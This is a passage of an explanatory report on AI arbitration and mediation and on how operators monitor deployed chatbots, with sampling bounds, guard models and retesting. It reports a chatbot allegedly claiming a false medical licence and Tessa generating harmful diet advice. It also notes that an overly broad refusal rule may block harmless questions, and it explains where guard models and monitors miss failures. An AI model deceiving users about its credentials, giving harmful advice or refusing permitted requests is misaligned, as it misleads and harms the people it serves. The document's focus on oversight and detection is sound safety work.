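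AAA's *AI Arbitrator* describes a system that summarises each side's claims and evidence and lets the parties correct the summaries. It then analyses the main issues and drafts an award, which a human arbitrator reviews, revises and issues. The parties never see the analysis or the draft award. A builder can therefore correct a misread invoice, but only the arbitrator can catch a bad inference from the invoice, and reviewers of AI drafts sometimes miss such errors.

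Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026) reports that the system had not produced any awards by March 2026, partly because both sides have to opt in. The AAA had already said in February that cases could take 30–45 days instead of 60–75, according to Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* (2026). At the midpoints of those ranges, the time saving would be about 44%. On its own page, the AAA gives a lower figure of 20–25%, which it attributes to "early results", and claims cost savings of at least 35%.

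The AAA also offers a Resolution Simulator, which uses the same technology to predict how an arbitrator might see a case before anyone files it. Quinn Emanuel says it can work from one party's submission alone. Either side could use it to learn which arguments the system favours, but a large contractor with many disputes would get more practice than a homeowner with one.

An AI system that ruled alone would face legal obstacles. Amy Schmitz, a law professor at Ohio State University, told Bloomberg Government that US courts might not enforce an award that no human had approved. In January 2026, the California Senate approved a bill to stop arbitrators from delegating decisions to generative AI. Slight human involvement may not be enough either. Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* reports a Canadian decision that set aside an award because of overreliance on AI. But US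 courts can overturn awards only on narrow grounds such as bias or misconduct, and generally cannot examine the arbitrator's reasoning, so a party who loses because of a poor AI draft may have no remedy.

### Do AI mediators settle more disputes?

Early tests judged what models wrote rather than whether the parties settled. For example, *Robots in the Middle* (Tan, Westermann and colleagues, 2024) found that models outperformed human annotators as mediators in a blind comparison on 50 written disputes.

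Hale and Gratch (2026), in *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, measured outcomes in 164 simulated disputes over an online purchase. In each dispute, a human participant played the seller and GPT-4o played an unhappy buyer. They could negotiate over a refund, apologies and the bad reviews they had given each other. Some disputes had an AI mediator running on GPT-5 models, some had a human novice as mediator, and some had no mediator.

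The parties failed to settle in 47.3% of disputes with the AI mediator, 58.0% with a human mediator and 54.2% with no mediator. With so few disputes, differences of this size could easily be due to chance. There was better evidence that the AI mediator calmed people down. Sellers' messages expressed less negative emotion after it intervened, while human mediators had no significant effect. However, another model scored the emotions, and its scores agreed only moderately with people's ratings of anger and poorly with their ratings of fear and sadness.

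The AI mediator suggested a trade-off at 38% of its opportunities to speak, compared with 7% for the human novices. It could do this partly because it, like the human mediators, saw how much each side valued each issue. Its suggestions could therefore reveal one side's priorities to the other. If it proposes that the seller give a full refund in return for a better review, the buyer may infer that the seller cares most about the review. Neither this experiment nor Yang and Nyarko's measured how much the parties could infer from such suggestions.

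Ratings of fairness are also weak evidence that a mediator is unbiased, because the parties do not see the other proposals it could have made. Tessler and colleagues tested for bias more directly. People in the minority made up 29% of a group on average, and their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first group statements and 0.36 in the revised ones, so the system did not simply side with the majority. The researchers also found no evidence that a slant in the system's statements explained the changes in participants' views.

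These results concern political opinions, so an operator would need its own test for deposits. It could give the agent the same dispute many times, first with a fluent landlord and a tenant who writes poor English, then with their writing styles swapped. If the proposed sum changes, the agent is favouring one party because of how they write.

### Steering and the right to refuse

A mediator that proposes terms influences the result even if it cannot impose one. Many sums between £250 and £350 would settle the deposit dispute, and the agent's proposal determines which one the parties discuss first. Hale and Gratch note that their AI mediator was more like an "evaluative" mediator, who suggests solutions, than one who only helps the parties communicate.

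Critics make a similar argument about the Habermas Machine. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) cites Palomo Hernández, who argues that the system's training data, its goal and its way of combining preferences all build in a view of what deliberation should achieve. It also cites Volpe's objection that deliberation need not aim at consensus.

The choice of rule can decide which statement wins. Suppose four people would rate statement A at 7 out of 7 and statement B at 5, while a fifth would rate A at 1 and B at 4. A rule that maximises the average rating picks A, by 5.8 to 4.8. A rule that protects the least satisfied person picks B. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, report that a predecessor of the Habermas Machine explored both kinds of rule. They see the choice as an advantage because it can be inspected, whereas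 a single chatbot's idea of a fair compromise is hidden in the model. But participants can object to the rule only if the operator tells them what it is.

Defenders of AI mediation can reply that the parties are free to refuse, and in Yang and Nyarko's experiment, ten of the 75 pairs did not adopt the agent's proposal. Human mediators steer people too. In the Habermas Machine experiments, participants' views also converged in rounds where they preferred the human mediator's statement.

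However, those pairs lost nothing by refusing, because they kept the deal they already had. A tenant who refuses a proposal has to wait for an adjudicator, so one who needs the money for her next deposit may accept a poor offer. Westermann and colleagues also warn that biased messages could lead to an unfair outcome even though the parties can ignore them.

The operator can make refusal easier by having the agent tell both parties, before they answer, what will happen if they refuse and how long that will take. The agent can also ask each party for ideas before it makes a suggestion, or offer several settlements that favour different sides. The operator could also forbid the agent from proposing sums, so that it only rewords and relays offers. This agent would steer the parties much less, but might leave the landlord and the tenant arguing over a carpet when both would have accepted £300.

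## Noticing when a limit has failed

If a mediating agent tells a tenant the lowest amount the landlord would accept, the tenant has no reason to report it and the landlord may never find out. A claimant who receives a wrong deadline may not learn of the mistake until she misses the real one. Operators therefore have to look for failures themselves. Tessa, a chatbot for preventing eating disorders, is an example of what can happen when operators wait for somebody else to find the failures.

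### Tessa

A team of psychologists built the chatbot Tessa with funding from the National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), a US charity, and the company Cass operated it. Tessa led women at risk of eating disorders through eight conversations on subjects such as exercise and critical comments. The team wrote all the replies in advance. Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, one of the team's leaders, later explained that the team did not think AI was ready for these users, according to Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023).

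Chan, Fitzsimmons-Craft and colleagues (2022), in *The Challenges in Designing a Prevention Chatbot for Eating Disorders*, report that seven reviewers read this early version's transcripts every month from December 2019 to May 2020, covering more than 150,000 lines in at most 60 hours. They found that even scripted replies could do harm. When Tessa asked users when they had felt best about their bodies, one said it was when she was underweight and could see her bones. Tessa replied that it was "awesome" that the user could recognise a moment of confidence. The team replaced most of this automatic praise with neutral wording. From 10 March 2020 onwards, the reviewers found only a few minor errors in 26,305 lines of users' comments.

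In 2022 Cass added a feature that let Tessa generate new replies. Cass's founder, Michiel Rauws, says the upgrade was part of NEDA's contract. NEDA's chief executive, Liz Thompson, says Cass never told NEDA about it and that NEDA would not have approved it.

Two warnings followed. In October 2022, the head of another eating disorders organisation sent screenshots of Tessa urging her to eat fruit instead of "unhealthy" snacks. The wording soon disappeared, though Rauws and Fitzsimmons-Craft disagree about whether it came from the original script. Early in 2023, according to Rauws, NEDA reported a generated answer that broke its guidelines, and Cass dealt with that too. Thompson says she does not know which answer he means.

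In late May 2023, NEDA was closing its telephone helpline and promoting its chatbot, Tessa. Sharon Maxwell, a consultant who had once had an eating disorder, asked Tessa how it supported people like her. Its suggestions included "healthy eating habits". When she asked for details, it advised her to lose one to two pounds a week, eat no more than 2,000 calories a day and maintain a daily deficit of 500 to 1,000 calories. She described the conversation on social media. *NEDA Suspends AI Chatbot for Giving Harmful Eating Disorder Advice* (2023) reports that NEDA at first dismissed the claims, then deleted its statement when evidence supported them. NEDA took Tessa down on 30 May, less than a day after Maxwell sent it her screenshots.

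A guard model that checks for general categories of harm would probably have passed this advice, because it would be unremarkable in a dieting app. But someone who knew the script could spot the problem quickly. Fitzsimmons-Craft read Maxwell's conversation and concluded that AI had generated the replies, according to KSHB's *Chatbot intended to help people with eating disorders turns harmful*. If anyone on her team had still been reading a few transcripts a month, they might have noticed the new feature long before Maxwell did. Cass and NEDA also seem to have treated each earlier report as a fault in one answer. After the report in early 2023, NEDA should have asked how a scripted chatbot could write an answer that nobody had scripted.

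### From the log to a change of scope

Monitoring starts with a log. For each message, the benefits office's software should record what the user wrote, the passages it retrieved, every tool call and its result, the guard's verdicts, and the draft and final replies. It should also record the versions of the model, prompt, documents and tools in use. Without these details, reviewers can see that an answer was wrong but not which step failed, as with the published answers from New York's MyCity chatbot.

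Software then checks every conversation. Simple rules can find failures with a recognisable form, such as a reply that includes a sum of money found in none of the retrieved passages. For less regular failures, the office can use an automated judge, a language model that scores conversations against written criteria. A judge can run after the user has the answer, so it can be slower and more thorough than a guard. GOV.UK Chat's live monitoring similarly flags possible problems for a person to review.

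The office's reviewers should read the flagged conversations and a random sample of the rest, because the software flags only the kinds of failure it can detect. Reviewers may want to read extra conversations about serious matters, such as appeals, but they should leave these extras out when estimating the overall failure rate.

The office should decide in advance which findings will trigger a pause, since staff in the middle of an incident may be tempted to wait for more evidence. A single disclosure of someone else's claim could be enough reason to disconnect the tool that reads records. If the agent gives wrong opening hours, the office might wait until this has happened several times in a week. Pausing early is easier if staff can turn off one function and leave the others running.

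The last step is to change the scope or the software so that the failure does not recur. Bunnings, an Australian hardware chain, had to do this in early 2026. The journalist Harry Booth reports that a customer in Queensland asked Bunnings's AI assistant how to replace the plug on an extension cord, and the assistant gave six steps. In Queensland this is work for a licensed electrician, and the Electrical Safety Office's *Don't do your own electrical work* lists it by name. Bunnings had introduced the assistant partly to give DIY advice, so checking only that the question was about DIY would not have blocked it.

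Bunnings responded by requiring the assistant to refer any request about electrical, plumbing or other licensed work to a qualified tradesperson, and put a notice saying so above the chat box. The rule is much broader than the failure. If the assistant applies it literally, it may refuse to tell customers which light bulb fits a lamp. Bunnings would need to test the rule on harmless questions like that one, as well as on the question about the plug.

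Regular human review seems to be uncommon, at least in mental health. *Safety Mechanisms and Risk Mitigation in Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots*, a review of published studies, found that only a few chatbots had ongoing human oversight and that most of the other studies reported no human monitoring during use. Oversight was strictest in a trial of Therabot, a therapy chatbot, where clinicians supervised every reply.

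### How much a clean sample proves

Suppose reviewers read n randomly chosen cases and find no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of such a clean sample is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the bound is approximately

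p = 3/n

After 250 clean cases, the failure rate could therefore still be as high as 1.2%. Reviewers would need about 3,000 clean cases to lower that bound to 0.1%. The formula also assumes that reviewers recognise every failure they read. If they recognise only half, the bound after 250 apparently clean cases doubles to 2.4%.

Sampling is even weaker at detecting a handful of serious errors. If seven cases are faulty and reviewers read a random 10% of all cases, they have about a 52% chance of finding at least one (1 − 0.9⁷). If they read 5%, the chance drops to about 30%. Utah plans to have physicians review 5–10% of Doctronic's renewals each month, so in a month with seven bad renewals, the physicians could easily miss all of them.

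Failures can be rare, as they were in a trial of the therapy chatbot Therabot. Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) reports that 106 people took part. They sent an average of 260 messages each, and staff had to correct 13 inappropriate replies, such as medical advice, according to the Center for Technology and Behavioral Health's *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*. If Therabot sent about as many replies as it received messages, staff corrected roughly one in 2,000. Reviewers reading a random 1% of the replies would have had only a 12% chance of seeing any of the 13. Staff also stepped in 15 times over safety concerns, such as suicidal thoughts, where a review at the end of the month could have come too late.

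Automatic flags help reviewers find rare failures, but they don't remove the uncertainty about unflagged conversations. Suppose the benefits office has 10,000 conversations in a month. Its software flags 200, and reviewers read those and a random 100 of the others. If they find no failures in the random 100, up to 3% of the 9,800 unflagged conversations, or nearly 300, could still contain one.

### Failures that build up over a conversation

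Some failures show up in a single message, such as a reply that tells a tenant to stop paying rent. Others appear only across several messages. The tenancy adviser might say that the landlord is late, then that courts can penalise late landlords, then that many tenants in this position lose patience. It has not recommended anything, but the tenant may reasonably believe that it has. A reviewer who reads each reply separately would pass all three.

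In *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains*, Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati (2026) argue that most safeguards check individual outputs and so miss this kind of drift. For example, they found that language models told to make small talk gradually returned to giving information and offering help. If a resident of a care home mentions the weekend's weather and a robot replies with a forecast, that single reply is acceptable, but the robot has failed if it responds this way whenever a resident tries to chat.

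Their system, Grounded Observer, adds a second component that checks each proposed reply against the whole conversation before the user receives it. Suppose a rule requires the agent to acknowledge a user's frustration. The observer estimates the user's frustration from the conversation, on a scale from 0 to 1, and scores the empathy of the proposed reply. If frustration is high, the reply should score at least 0.50, but each rule has a tolerance. With a tolerance of 0.05, a reply that scores 0.47 passes and one that scores 0.21 fails. When a reply fails, the observer sends the model a description of the problem, and the model writes another reply. The operator can limit the number of attempts and have the software send a fixed reply if they all fail.

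Ramnauth and colleagues used versions of this system for small talk, for practising social skills at home with autistic adults, and for calming distressed pupils in schools. The school version had one observer for each activity and another that decided when to switch activities. This made faults easier to locate, because staff could ask whether the robot had chosen the wrong activity or carried out the right one badly.

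Ramnauth and colleagues acknowledge that these three uses do not show that the observer works better than other methods. They also warn that it "may fail silently" when it cannot detect the feature a rule depends on. An observer that does not recognise sarcasm, for instance, may underestimate a user's frustration and let a cold reply through without recording a problem. Operators can run similar checks on stored conversations, but human reviewers should still read some conversations in full.

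### Automated judges and revised rules

An automated judge can read every conversation, but it can miss failures or flag conversations that are fine. Broadhurst, Safi and colleagues (2026), in *Lattice*, tested the guard model LlamaGuard on 652 conversations, half of them harmful. Of the conversations it flagged, 98% were harmful, but it missed half of all the harmful ones. An operator who checked only the flagged conversations would have seen few errors and thought the model excellent.

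Overall agreement with human reviewers can be just as misleading, because when failures are rare, even a judge that passes everything will nearly always agree with the reviewers. The operator should instead measure what share of known failures the judge catches, for example by giving it old failures mixed with ordinary conversations. The operator should measure each kind of failure separately, because a judge may be better at catching some kinds than others. NatWest's automated ratings matched experts' ratings much better on factual accuracy than on empathy. If the judge runs on the same model as the agent, it may also share the agent's misunderstandings.

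People disagree too, and Chan and colleagues relied on each reviewer's judgement without measuring whether the seven reviewers would have picked out the same problems. Having two people read some of the same conversations would show whether the written scope is clear enough for people or models to apply consistently.

Lattice revises a guard's rules in response to the guard's mistakes. It starts with 100 conversations that people have labelled as harmful or harmless. A language model writes rules and tests them on simulated conversations. It broadens a rule or writes another when the rules miss a harmful conversation, and narrows any rule that flags a harmless one. It also deletes rules that never trigger and merges similar ones. If the F1 score falls, the system goes back to the best earlier version. In one run, 23 rules became six and F1 rose from 82% to 93%. On the separate 652 conversations,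 the rules caught 93% of the harmful ones and had an F1 of 91%.

Broadhurst and colleagues report a false positive rate of 10% for Lattice's rules and consider it appropriate where a missed harm is worse than a false alarm. But half of the test conversations were harmful. Where harmful conversations are rare, most flags would be wrong, as with other guards. If 100 of an operator's 10,000 conversations were harmful, the rules would correctly flag 93 and wrongly flag about 990 others. Reviewers could still use the flags to decide what to read first.

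After deployment, Lattice looks for gaps by comparing its specialised rules with a general safety check. On 100 unlabelled conversations about ethical questions, the general check flagged eight that the rules had missed. The system generated 24 variations on them and made five changes to the rules, and F1 rose from 86% to 93%. This may overstate the improvement, because the score appears to come from the same 100 conversations that revealed the gaps. The method cannot find failures that both the rules and the general check miss. It would probably not have caught Tessa's diet advice, which was harmful only because of who was asking. Operators therefore also need to add failures that their own reviewers find.

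### Relying on complaints

Users' complaints take little effort to collect, and they sometimes reveal that a limit has failed. In 2026 Woolworths, an Australian supermarket chain, removed some old scripted lines from its AI assistant after feedback from customers, who could easily tell that the assistant should not be talking about its mother. According to the University of Sydney's *Woolworths AI agent rambled about its mother* (2026), the assistant had probably produced these lines when a customer entered something that looked like a date of birth.

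Bad advice is harder for users to notice. Sharon Maxwell, who reported bad advice from NEDA's chatbot Tessa, worked in the field of eating disorders, as did the woman who alerted NEDA to Tessa's snack advice in October 2022. The users most at risk might have welcomed such advice.

Having many users does not guarantee that someone will report a failure, either. "Emilie", the Character.AI chatbot that Pennsylvania sued over, had more than 45,000 interactions by mid-April 2026, according to the law firm Dechert's summary of the complaint. The state alleges that the chatbot claimed to have a Pennsylvania medical licence and gave a false licence number. The lawsuit followed an investigation by a state task force, according to the Commonwealth of Pennsylvania's *Shapiro Administration Sues Character.AI*. Operators can investigate on a smaller scale by having staff pose as users and ask the agent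 for things it should refuse.

A low number of complaints is therefore weak evidence that an agent is safe. But a single credible complaint should lead the operator to search its logs for similar conversations, because the person who complained is unlikely to be the only one affected.

### Logging and confidentiality

Reviewers can find failures only by reading what people told the agent. Chan and colleagues quote a user who asked Tessa whether anyone else would know what they said. Tessa did not answer and tried to return to its programme. The research team was reading the transcripts. The programme's introduction had covered privacy, but this user evidently did not know who could read the conversation. An agent should be able to answer that question accurately whenever a user asks.

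Operators can reduce the intrusion by removing names and account numbers before review, limiting who may read the logs and deleting them after a fixed period. Each measure makes some failures harder to find. A reviewer cannot check a tenant's deadline if the software has removed the date she paid her deposit. If the office deletes its logs after 30 days, it will have no record of the conversation when a claimant discovers six months later that the agent misled her. The office could keep the facts that determined the answer longer than the free text around them. In mediation, the people who review private chats should have no role in deciding the dispute.

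Confidentiality can also keep others from learning about a failure. Rauws declined to describe the answer that Cass corrected in early 2023, saying the company would need permission from the user who asked the question. An operator and its vendor could agree to share a reworded account of every failure, with the user's details removed, so that privacy does not prevent either from investigating.

### Retesting after a change

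Tessa did well in early transcript reviews, but those reviews were poor evidence of its safety once Cass had added generated replies. Even small changes can cause new faults. In January 2020, Chan and colleagues added an automatic reminder for users who had not entered an ID number. Tessa then stopped recognising some requests to opt out, so people who wrote "STOP" kept receiving messages. The researchers recommend reviewing a chatbot regularly even after it is supposedly finished.

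The operator should keep a fixed set of tests and run it after any change to the model, prompt, documents or tools. The set should include past failures, each in several wordings, and many questions that the agent ought to answer. It should also include whole conversations, since a new model may handle single questions well but drift from its limits sooner as a conversation goes on. Replies can vary between runs, so the operator should run each test several times.

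The operator can add tests that suit the change, such as more in-scope questions after adding to the prompt, or more cases that need a person after changing the model. It should also retest the automated judge whenever it changes the judge's model or criteria, because a sudden fall in reported failures could come from a more lenient judge.

None of this helps if the operator doesn't know about the change. Its contract can require the vendor to announce changes in advance and let the operator test them before users see them. Regular checks can also reveal unannounced changes. For example, NEDA could have asked Tessa a few unexpected questions every week and checked the replies for sentences that weren't in the approved script.

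Earlier clean samples also lose much of their value after a major change. An operator that reads 100 random conversations a month and finds no failures for a year has 1,200 clean cases, which puts the upper bound on the failure rate at 0.25%. But if the vendor replaced the model at the end of November, only December's 100 conversations come from the new version, and the upper bound for that version is 3%.
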